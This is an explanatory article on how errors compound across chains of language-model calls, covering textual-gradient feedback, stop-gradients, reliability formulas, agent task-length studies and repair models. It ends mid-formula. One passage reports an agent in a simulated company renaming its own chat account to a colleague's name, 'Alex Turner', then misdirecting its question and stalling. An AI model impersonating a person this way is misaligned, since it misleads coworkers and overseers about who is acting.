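# How errors build up across long chains of language-model calls, and whether blocking feedback limits them

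## What travels forward and backward along a chain of language-model calls?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Many AI systems now split a job among several uses of such a model, often with other software in between, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Researchers call these compound AI systems. Each use of the model is a call, with its own instructions (the prompt) and input. Calls form a chain when each takes the output of earlier calls as its input, and the number of calls is the chain's depth. Calls nearer the start are upstream, and those nearer the final output are downstream.

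Mistakes can travel along a chain in both directions. A call that makes an error passes faulty text forward to the next call. Mistakes can also travel backward when developers try to improve the prompts. In one popular method, a language model criticises the final output, and written criticism is then sent back through the chain, call by call. That criticism can be wrong, vague or aimed at the wrong call. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that blocking the criticism at well-chosen points keeps its errors below a fixed level, however long the chain is.

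### One question, five parts

HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, built a pipeline for it that Huang and colleagues later reused. It has five parts, in this order:

1. The question rewriter restates the question.
2. The information extractor turns the restated question into search keywords.
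3. The retriever fetches Wikipedia passages that match the keywords.
4. The hint generator boils the passages down to hints.
5. The answer generator produces a short answer from the hints.

Four of the five components are calls to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The fifth, the retriever, is search software with no prompt, and its only adjustable setting is the number of passages it returns. So the chain is four model calls deep, with the retriever in the middle.

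One of the questions is which medium-duty truck engine Chevrolet also put into its intermediate and pony cars. The right answer is the Chevrolet Big Block, but the pipeline returned "Chevrolet small-block V8 engine", a different family of engines. Huang and colleagues trace the fault to the search, whose keywords did not include "Big Block". The answer generator correctly reported what the hints contained, but they pointed to the wrong engine.

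This is how errors usually travel forward. In the general pattern Wu and colleagues describe, a model misreads a query, the search returns irrelevant material, and every later step works on bad input. This happens partly because each call replaces the text it received with new text. If the hints omit a fact, the answer generator cannot use it unless the model remembers it from training.

The final score is little help in tracing the error to the search keywords. HotpotQA's usual measure is F1, which rewards words that an answer shares with the correct one. Under the standard calculation, the small-block answer still earns about 0.29 out of 1, because both answers contain the word "Chevrolet".

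### From criticism to a new prompt

A developer could read through the failed run and fix the prompts by hand. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, automated the job with a software library of the same name. It works in a loop:

1. The pipeline runs on a question, and the software records what went into each call and what came out.
2. An evaluator compares the final output with the goal and produces a verdict. The evaluator can be another language-model call or an ordinary program, such as a set of tests for computer code.
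3. A further call receives the final output and the verdict, and returns advice on how the output should have differed.
4. Another call receives the prompt that led to this output, the output itself and the advice from step 3, and explains how to improve the prompt. The same request, applied to the input that came from the previous call, yields criticism of that earlier output. Step 4 then starts again one call further upstream.
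5. Once the criticism has reached every prompt, a rewriting call takes each old prompt with the criticism of it and produces a new one.

The literature calls this criticism a textual gradient, though textual feedback is a plainer name. A hop is one step of feedback from a call to the call before it. If several later calls use the same text, the software gathers criticism from all of them. The process adds at most one criticism call for each link in the system. A part without a prompt, like the retriever, has nothing to rewrite, so *LLM-AutoDiff* (Yin and Wang, 2025) lets feedback pass through such parts to earlier calls.

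The procedure can work well. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to criticise the work of the weaker GPT-3.5, accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. But that system had only one prompt to improve, so the criticism had to pass back through very few steps.

In the Chevrolet case, the feedback had to pass through more steps, and Huang and colleagues list what TextGrad produced at each one. TextGrad advised the answer generator to review which engine family suits heavier-duty uses, which was at least on the right track. It then suggested that the hint generator distinguish Chevrolet's engine families more specifically. The information extractor received "Improve retrieval of Chevrolet engine types." By then the feedback no longer mentioned heavy-duty use, and the retriever never received the search term it needed.

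In this example, the feedback reaches the extractor before the retriever, although in the pipeline the retriever sits between the extractor and the hint generator. The practical conclusion is the same in either order. The retriever searches with keywords that the extractor supplies, so the extractor's prompt is the one that has to change, and the advice that reached the extractor would fit almost any failed question about Chevrolet engines.

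A better rewrite of the prompt would add a general rule, for instance to include the names of rival product families among the keywords. Adding "search for Big Block" would have helped with this question, but the same prompt has to serve every other question in the set, and a line about Chevrolet engines would be useless for most of them. Huang and colleagues' rewriting instructions forbid copying specific names into a prompt for this reason. The specific detail still has to reach the rewriting call, because without it the call has nothing to generalise from.

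### Three faults in feedback

The Chevrolet case illustrates what Huang and colleagues call signal blockage, in which feedback reaches the upstream call that caused the error but is too vague to act on. In the two other faults they name, feedback reaches the wrong call.

Downstream over-correction occurs when a downstream call is made to repair an upstream fault. If the feedback had pushed the answer generator to say "Big Block" when its hints pointed to the small block, the generator could have complied only by going against the hints and guessing. A prompt that encourages guessing will reduce accuracy on questions where the hints are right.

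Upstream pollution is the reverse. Suppose the search had found the right passage and the hints had included the Big Block, but the answer generator had misread them. If the extractor then receives the criticism as a criticism of keywords, the rewriting call will change a prompt that was working.

To see how common these faults are, Huang and colleagues had four PhD-level annotators label feedback messages from 50 optimisation trajectories on HotpotQA. With TextGrad, about 35% of messages showed signal blockage, 25% downstream over-correction and 15% upstream pollution. Only about a quarter were clean, meaning the responsible call received specific instructions it could use. The annotators disagreed on just one case before discussion, so the categories seem clear enough to apply. The percentages are rough and come from one pipeline built on one small model.

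### How far the comparison with gradients goes

The word "gradient" comes from the training of neural networks. In a toy network with an input of 2, the first layer multiplies the input by a weight of 3, giving 6, and the second layer multiplies that by a weight of 0.5, giving an output of 3. If the correct output is 5, the squared error is 4. Backpropagation works backward from this error using the chain rule of calculus, multiplying how strongly each quantity depends on the one before it. This gives a gradient of −24 for the second weight and −4 for the first. Training then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the second weight becomes 0.74 and the first becomes 3.04, which raises the output to about 4.5 and reduces the squared error to about 0.25.

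TextGrad passes feedback back through the chain much as backpropagation passes gradients. Feedback moves in reverse order, and each step needs only local information and the criticism from the next call downstream. Backpropagation sums the gradients from several examples, whereas TextGrad concatenates the criticisms.

The content of textual feedback differs from that of a numerical gradient, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves call the gradient "a metaphor". Any two correct programs will compute the same derivative of a function, but a model asked twice for criticism may give different advice. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that textual gradients also have no equivalent of the step size. Numerical gradients fade by shrinking, while textual ones fade by losing detail. Chen, Deng and colleagues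 (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, give the example of a precise correction to a loop condition in a program, which may become advice to improve the algorithm's efficiency after several rounds of compression.

Melcer and colleagues also tested the comparison by experiment. If textual feedback behaved like a gradient, training on wrong answers should sharply reduce accuracy. They swapped in wrong answers on three sets of questions (graduate-level science, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with made-up operators) and found no significant drop in accuracy on any set. Removing the answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles. They also saw no overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise a small training set. After 100 steps on 30 questions, accuracy on those questions was about the same as after the first pass. Their explanation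 is that the rewritten prompts mostly pick up general advice about format and method, and rarely anything from a particular question.

In one of their cases, mistaken feedback improved accuracy. The task was a set of logic puzzles in which "unknown" is occasionally the right answer, but the model gave it far too often. A critic call wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite solution. The feedback generalized this to all such puzzles, and the new prompt all but banned "unknown". This helped because the model's "unknown" answers had usually been wrong.

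These results are a reason for caution about applying theorems about neural networks to language-model calls, but they do not settle what happens in a chain of them. Melcer and colleagues optimised single prompts and used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of their comparisons used only five runs each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The term "stop-gradient" also comes from neural networks. In ordinary training, it is an instruction that a programmer places at a chosen point in the network. Numbers pass forward through it unchanged, but on the way back it replaces the gradient with zero. With a stop-gradient between the two layers of the toy network, the output is still 3. The second weight still has a gradient of −24 and still improves, while the first weight now has a gradient of 0 and stays at 3. A stop-gradient blocks all corrections, good or bad, and programmers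 use it to protect parts of a network that they do not want to train.

With textual feedback, a stop-gradient stops criticism from passing further upstream. In TextResNet, a language model decides case by case whether to apply one. This makes it more selective than the neural-network version but also fallible, since the model can let bad criticism through or block criticism that should have reached the upstream call.

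### Putting numbers on feedback

To study how errors in feedback build up, theorists treat feedback as if it were a number with two parts, signal and noise. The signal is the part that correctly describes what a call should change. The noise is the rest, which is wrong, irrelevant or meant for another call.

Suppose the extractor's keywords should become more specific by 2 points on some scale, and the feedback from four questions amounts to increases of 3, 1, 4 and 0 points. The signal is 2 each time, which leaves noise of +1, −1, +2 and −2. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers scatters, and it equals the average of their squared distances from their mean. The noise averages zero, so its variance is (1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.5.

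The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean square of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. The mean square of a constant signal of 2 is 4, so the SNR is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Suppose the feedback crosses one more hop, which adds noise that also has variance 2.5 and is uncorrelated with the first. Variances of uncorrelated noise add, so the total is 5 and the SNR drops to 0.8. The signal is as strong as before, but the extra noise makes it harder to detect.

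Huang and colleagues define the ratio slightly differently, with the variance of the signal in the numerator. Taken literally, that would give a steady signal of 2 an SNR of zero, because a constant has no variance, even though the signal is good advice. Using the mean square avoids this problem. Variance also misses constant errors in the noise. If every message overshot by exactly 3 points, the noise would have zero variance, but every message would still be misleading.

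Real criticism has no such scale, so these quantities belong to a simplified model of feedback. The three faults fit the model fairly well. Signal blockage is a loss of signal, and the other two faults are noise because their advice belongs to a different call. The ban on "unknown" fits less well because it was false criticism that improved the score.

### Today's answer and the next prompt

Forward errors make the current answer worse, while backward errors interfere with attempts to improve the system. Once a developer stops optimising, no feedback flows, and the pipeline keeps answering questions with its existing prompts. A stop-gradient blocks only feedback, so it cannot fix an answer that is already going wrong. Similarly, checking the hints before they reach the answer generator would not change any prompts.

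When poor feedback leads to a bad rewrite of a prompt, the backward error becomes a forward error that can recur on every later question. To prevent this in their prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues accepted a new prompt only if it scored better on a separate set of questions. This check catches many harmful rewrites, but it cannot produce a good one when the feedback lost a necessary detail, such as the name of an engine, several steps earlier.

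## How fast does the chance of a correct answer fall as calls are added?

The simplest model of forward errors treats every call as either right or wrong. It uses one number, the per-call error rate ε, which is the chance that a call goes wrong when its input is correct. The first call is right with probability 1 − ε. When it is, the second call receives correct input and is also right with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that both are right is (1 − ε)². Each further call multiplies the result by 1 − ε again. A chain of n calls is therefore fully correct with probability

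(1 − ε)^n

If each model call were wrong 5% of the time, all four calls in the HotpotQA pipeline would be right about 81% of the time, and all calls in a chain of a hundred would be right about 0.6% of the time.

The half-success length is the number of calls at which the chance of a fully correct chain falls to one half. Setting (1 − ε)^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε). This is about 69 calls when ε = 1% and about 693 when ε = 0.1%.

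| Error rate per call | 4 calls all right | 100 calls all right | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.003% | 7 calls |
| 5% | 81% | 0.6% | 14 calls |
| 1% | 96% | 37% | 69 calls |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 90% | 693 calls |
| 0.01% | 99.96% | 99% | 6,931 calls |

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

For small error rates, ln(1 − ε) is approximately −ε, so the half-success length is about 0.69/ε, and halving the error rate roughly doubles it. A one-point gain in per-call accuracy therefore adds more calls when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 91% extends the half-success length from 6.6 calls to 7.3, while going from 98% to 99% extends it from 34 to 69.

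In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to question whether progress in language models has slowed. Suppose successive models have half-success lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Their accuracies on a single step would be about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Progress would appear to be slowing on a single-step test, where the gains shrink from 21 points to 4, even though each model can complete twice as many steps as the one before with the same chance of success.

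If a failed chain is rerun from the start, the same arithmetic makes the average number of attempts needed grow exponentially with the chain's length. At a 1% error rate per call, a chain of 69 calls needs two attempts on average, and a chain of 690 calls needs about a thousand, because every extra 69 calls halves the chance of success. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this growth as a reason to save intermediate results and retry only the step that failed.

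### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the formula is an argument against language models themselves. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each one based on the tokens before it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that if each token has a fixed chance of sending the answer permanently off course, a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the argument to a paper LeCun published in 2022. In March 2023, LeCun put it on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

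On this view, a model with a 1% error rate per token has an even chance of going wrong within about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph. With a 0.1% error rate, it has an even chance of going wrong within about 700 tokens.

Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people use. The formula assumes that the error rate never changes, that errors are independent, and that a wrong token can never be corrected. A system that checks its work, such as by running a proof through a proof checker, can go back and try again. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which an answer can go wrong and later be corrected. If that model fits measured success rates better, the useful comparison is between language models with and without a checker, and the argument gives no reason to abandon language models. The post does not report a result for this test.

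The formula guarantees eventual failure, but the length at which failure becomes likely depends entirely on the error rate, which the argument does not include. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, could add up 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy. If each addition took only one token and each token had a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, the model would have succeeded about 11% of the time. Its higher score could be because its tokens are very rarely wrong or because it corrects its mistakes as it goes.

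### What the formula assumes

For a chain of calls, the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, the chain cannot recover from an error, and every call must be right for the final answer to be right.

If the error rate differs from call to call, the success probabilities still multiply. Moderate unevenness makes little difference. Two calls with error rates of 0% and 20% are both right 80% of the time, compared with 81% for two calls at 10% each. A rate that climbs steadily along the chain matters more, because the chance of a correct answer then falls faster than the early error rates would suggest.

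If later calls can repair earlier mistakes, the chance of a correct final output can level off above zero as the chain grows. How well this repair works in practice depends on the checks, which the next section covers.

Requiring every call to be right is often too strict. In the HotpotQA pipeline, a hint generator that includes one irrelevant fact has made a mistake, but the answer generator may ignore that fact. If only 20 of 100 calls affect the answer, the exponent is 20, and at a 1% error rate the chance of success is 82%, compared with 37% if all 100 calls had to be right.

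Independence takes longer to explain, partly because published work has the direction of its effect the wrong way round.

### Correlated failures

The derivation at the start of this section multiplied together the chances that each call is right given that everything before it was right. By the chain rule of probability, that product is exact whether or not the calls are independent. Liu and colleagues use the same fact to prove a reliability bound for chains with retries. Correlation between calls matters when a developer starts instead from each call's overall error rate, which is how often the call does its own job wrongly across all runs, including runs that had already gone wrong.

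Suppose two calls each go wrong in 10% of runs. If their failures are unrelated, both are right in 81% of runs. If they always fail in the same runs, both are right in 90%. If they never fail together, both are right in 80%.

The spread is much wider for long chains. If each of 100 calls goes wrong in 1% of runs, 37% of runs are flawless when failures are independent, and 99% (1 − ε) are flawless when failures are perfectly correlated. If every run contains exactly one failure, no run is flawless. Positive correlation concentrates the same number of mistakes in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

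Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), however, report in *Beyond pass@1* that success fell faster as tasks got longer than it would if errors were independent. They attribute the gap to positive correlation between errors. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a human would need. Average success on a single attempt was 76.3% for tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% for 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% for 30 to 120 minutes, and 52.1% for longer tasks.

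The prediction treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long tasks is 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo solved 53.5% of short tasks, so its predicted rate on medium tasks is 0.535², or 28.6%, but it solved 12.1%.

Those two examples are not typical, because eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same rule predicted. For Mistral Nemo, one of the eight, the rule predicted 8% and the result was 12%.

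The assumed lengths are also hard to defend. The midpoints of the first three time ranges are 2.5, 17.5 and 75 minutes, so by human time a medium task is about 7 times as long as a short one, and a long task about 30 times. With a factor of 7, the prediction for Mistral Nemo on medium tasks drops to about 1%, well below the actual 12.1%. But human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. Without a count of steps, we can't make a sound prediction to compare the results with.

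As further evidence that errors lead to more errors, they report that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But errors have had little time to spread by the first subtask, and a simpler explanation is that longer tasks tend to start with harder subtasks.

The proposed mechanism is that a confused agent tends to stay confused. That is plausible, but it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run because it applies only after the first mistake. In a chain of 100 calls with an error rate of 1% until the first mistake and 50% from then on, the chance of a flawless run is still 37%. The other runs get much worse. The average number of mistakes across all runs rises from 1, at a constant 1% error rate, to about 19, and a later call that might have repaired one mistake would now have dozens to repair.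 A developer who saw only the overall error rate of 19% and assumed errors were independent would expect a flawless run less than once in a billion attempts.

### Planting mistakes in the record

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the error rate before a first mistake from the error rate after it. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 100 sequences each. At first, they told the models to reply with only the total, without written reasoning.

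All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn for half the runs to fail by then, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. The models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they had difficulty keeping a running total while doing both.

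Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as right if the new total followed correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on by this measure. Possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into a chosen share of the earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no wrong totals, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. Three much larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect under the same condition. As the share of planted mistakes rose, accuracy fell in both the large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning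 and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

The clean-record condition measures the error rate after a correct history, ε in the formula. If accuracy declines in this condition, flawless runs become rarer. Planted mistakes show what happens after a run has already gone wrong. Self-conditioning therefore cannot have ended Qwen3-32B's flawless runs, although it helps explain why runs that went wrong kept getting worse.

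Earlier mistakes had little effect on models trained to reason at length. With Qwen3's thinking mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. This may be because the training rewards correct results rather than likely continuations, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each time. The Gemma3 models, which lack this training, still did worse after planted mistakes when asked to reason step by step. Showing the model only the most recent turns did help, but this suits only tasks where older turns can safely be left out.

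Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one response. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once, even those with hundreds of billions of parameters. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers at 80% accuracy, Grok 4 could add 384, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about 0.01% per number. These four models are from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real work.

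It is also a single conversation, whereas a call in a pipeline usually receives the text it needs and no transcript of earlier failures. Self-conditioning is likely to matter most for agents that keep one growing record of everything they have done. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in annotated records of failed agent runs and estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures depend on judgement because it is often unclear in such tasks which step was the mistake.

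### Is the failure rate constant over a long task?

The number of steps in a long agent task is hard to define, so researchers often measure length by the time a human would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months.

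Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fits METR's data roughly as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. This is the formula (1 − ε)^n with n counting minutes instead of calls, and the half-success length is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. High reliability requires much shorter tasks, and an agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under a minute.

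The model also predicts that an agent's 80% length is about 0.32 times its half-life. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data.

A constant failure rate fits the human results less well. About half of the human attempts succeeded at the 1.5-hour mark, and more than 20% still did at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate predicts about 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, but that comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should be squared.) Humans may be better at noticing and fixing their mistakes, or the result could come from mixing people of different ability.

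In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that agents' failure rate probably falls as a task proceeds rather than staying constant. The evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success at length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a κ below 1 gives a falling one. Fits to METR's data put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. With κ = 0.7, an agent that succeeds half the time at one hour would succeed 32% of the time at two hours, compared with 25% under a constant rate. But it would do worse on shorter tasks, succeeding 65% of the time at half an hour, compared with 71% under a constant rate.

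*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot establish that the failure rate falls within any task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.2% per minute and the other half 1.8%. The average rate starts at 1%. At 100 minutes, the overall success rate is 49%, compared with the 37% that a constant 1% rate on every task would give. The failure rate among the surviving runs is then only about 0.47% per minute. This average falls because most runs on the hard tasks have failed, leaving mainly runs on the easy ones, and not because any run has become more reliable. Ord's 2025 paper had raised this possibility in a footnote.

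Running the same task several times gives the missing information. Zhao assumes that an agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's difficulty and k determines how the failure rate changes within the task. Two separate runs then both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the failure rate within each task is constant, then k = 1, and the chance of two successes at any length equals the chance of one success at twice that length. A factor smaller than two means the failure rate rises during a task, and a larger factor means it falls.

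Zhao applied this to tens of thousands of runs in METR's two public data releases. No model's 95% interval in the main analyses lay entirely within the range for a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, runs from separate batches suggested a rising rate. The results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five strong models with suitable data showed a rise, but none of the ten strong models clearly did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people.

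All of this depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty. A rising rate could also mean either that agents become less reliable as they work or that, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to tell which explanation is right. The running-total experiment did this for a very simple task.

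*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents and concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Some of the studies it reviewed found that failures cluster at particular stages of a task, or that a run shows signs of trouble before it fails. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model also had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered, and the collapses did not seem to depend on how full the model's context was. Mistakes were therefore strongly positively correlated, with most runs fairly clean and a few disastrous, a pattern that an average success curve does not show.

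### When an answer can be partly right

So far an answer has been either right or wrong. Estimates and summaries can be slightly wrong or very wrong, and an extra step can improve a flawed one as well as damage it. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe a chain of reasoning steps in this way. The current answer lies some distance from the correct one, and each step changes that distance:

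new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here α measures how well the step addresses what is wrong with the answer. It is 1 for a perfectly aimed step, 0 for an irrelevant one and negative for a misleading one. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the answer moves in response. When steps are well aimed, the error left over from the starting point (the bias) shrinks, but each step adds new random error (the variance). Jin and colleagues present a theorem that the expected squared error must first fall and then rise, so there is always a single best number of steps.

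Their own formula for the simplest case contradicts this. If γ, α and the variance of the noise stay constant, each step shrinks the old noise along with the old bias, so the accumulated noise approaches a fixed level. But the proof relies on that noise growing without limit. The total error falls at every step if it starts above the fixed level and rises at every step if it starts below it. An intermediate depth can be best only under a further assumption, such as noise that grows as the chain gets longer.

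For example, if the squared error starts at 16, the steps are perfectly aimed (α = 1) and γ = 0.5, each step cuts the squared error to a quarter and adds a quarter of the noise variance. The table compares noise whose variance stays at 1 with noise whose variance starts at 1 and rises by 1 at each step.

| Steps | Expected squared error, constant noise | Expected squared error, growing noise |
|---|---|---|
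| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.57 |

Adding steps always helps when noise is constant, though each step helps less than the one before. If noise grows, the best depth is three steps. Growing noise is a reasonable assumption for some models, because the smaller models in the running-total experiment became less accurate over time even with a clean record.

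Jin and colleagues also showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were ordinary, and others were invented, hidden rules, such as one for a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On the hidden rules, the four models that reasoned at length did worse than the four that did not. For one hidden chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

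These results show that extended reasoning can do harm, but they are weak evidence for a best depth because they compare different models, not shorter and longer reasoning by the same model. In every game, the researchers attributed fewer than 8% of failures to stopping too early or too late. Roughly 80% or more came from mistakes within the steps, often needless arithmetic such as calculating the straight-line distance between two chess squares. Accuracy on the hidden rules improved when the researchers gave the models a fixed template, worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens, but the template and examples changed the content of the steps as well as their number. The token limit alone brought moderate gains in all four games, which is the closest the experiments come to showing that shorter reasoning was better.

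## Can checks along the way stop forward errors from building up?

The formula (1 − ε)^n assumes that a chain never recovers from an error. In practice, a later call may detect an impossible date, or a failed test may trigger another attempt at a program. In the simplest model with repair, each call spoils the work so far with probability ε if it is right, and repairs it with probability r if it is wrong.

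Suppose a share w of all runs is wrong at some point in the chain. One call later, the share is

new w = w × (1 − r) + (1 − w) × ε

The share of wrong runs, w, stops changing when as many runs recover as go wrong, which happens at w = ε/(ε + r). With ε = 1% and r = 10%, w is 1/11, or about 9%. Without repair, r is zero and the formula gives 100%, so every run eventually goes wrong.

| Calls | Wrong runs, no repair | Wrong runs, r = 10% | Wrong runs, r = 50% |
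|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 99% | 9.1% | 2.0% |

Even weak checks can limit how far errors build up. With r = 10%, each call misses nine out of ten existing errors, but the share of wrong runs never rises above 9.1%, because any error that one call misses is checked again at the next.

The formula relies on r staying constant, but real repair rates probably depend on what has already happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a system that edits code. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of the gap may arise because harder edits fail more often. If errors become harder to fix as later calls build on them, the share of wrong runs will settle at a higher level than the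 formula predicts.

### The final answer or every answer

Even if the chance that the work is in a wrong state levels off at 9%, a long run will probably still contain errors. At an error rate of 1% per call, a run of 100 calls has a 37% chance of containing no errors, whatever the value of r. With r = 10%, about eight of the 100 calls on average leave the work in a wrong state.

If only the final version counts, as with a draft report or a program that must pass its tests, an error that a later call fixes does no harm beyond the lost time. But payments and sent emails take effect at once, so repair comes too late. Attempting a repair can also do more damage. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark in which an agent carries out an action but the confirmation gets lost. Retrying repeated the action's external effects in 53% of trials.

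Tasks of this kind need a check that catches the mistake before anything uses the call's output. Such a check lowers ε itself, so it also raises the chance of a run with no errors.

### Errors that become permanent

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing done, although for most of those turns the agent could still have recovered by noticing that Alex had never received the question.

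The two-state model cannot represent such an ending, so Wang and colleagues add a third state. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each call, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability ε. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. If b is zero, this reduces to the repair model.

With the illustrative values ε = 3% and b = 5%, and no repair, about 11% of runs get through 100 calls without failing. With r = 25%, about 64% do. A contaminated run fails before it is repaired with probability b/(r + b), which is 17% when r = 25% and 100% when r is zero. The repair rate r depends heavily on detection, because an agent will rarely repair an undetected error.

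Long-run survival in this model depends about as much on the error rate ε as on r, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on r. From the 64% case, doubling r to 50% raises survival to 77%, and halving ε to 1.5% raises it to 79%.

Repair also cannot keep the survival rate steady here, because as long as b is above zero, some runs fail permanently in every stretch of the chain. With r = 25%, only about 1% of runs would survive 1,000 calls. The steady state in the two-state model therefore depends on errors staying fixable for as long as they last.

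### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem with hardware long before language models existed. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann that was printed in 1956, treated error as an essential part of computing rather than an accident. Von Neumann wanted to know whether a circuit could give reliable results if each of its parts sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that it could, because animal brains perform long computations with noisy components.

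His method was to run copies of a computation side by side and repeatedly compare them with a majority gate, a part that takes three inputs and outputs whichever value appears at least twice. Suppose each input is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, and the gate itself fails with probability ε. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the output is wrong with probability

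ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

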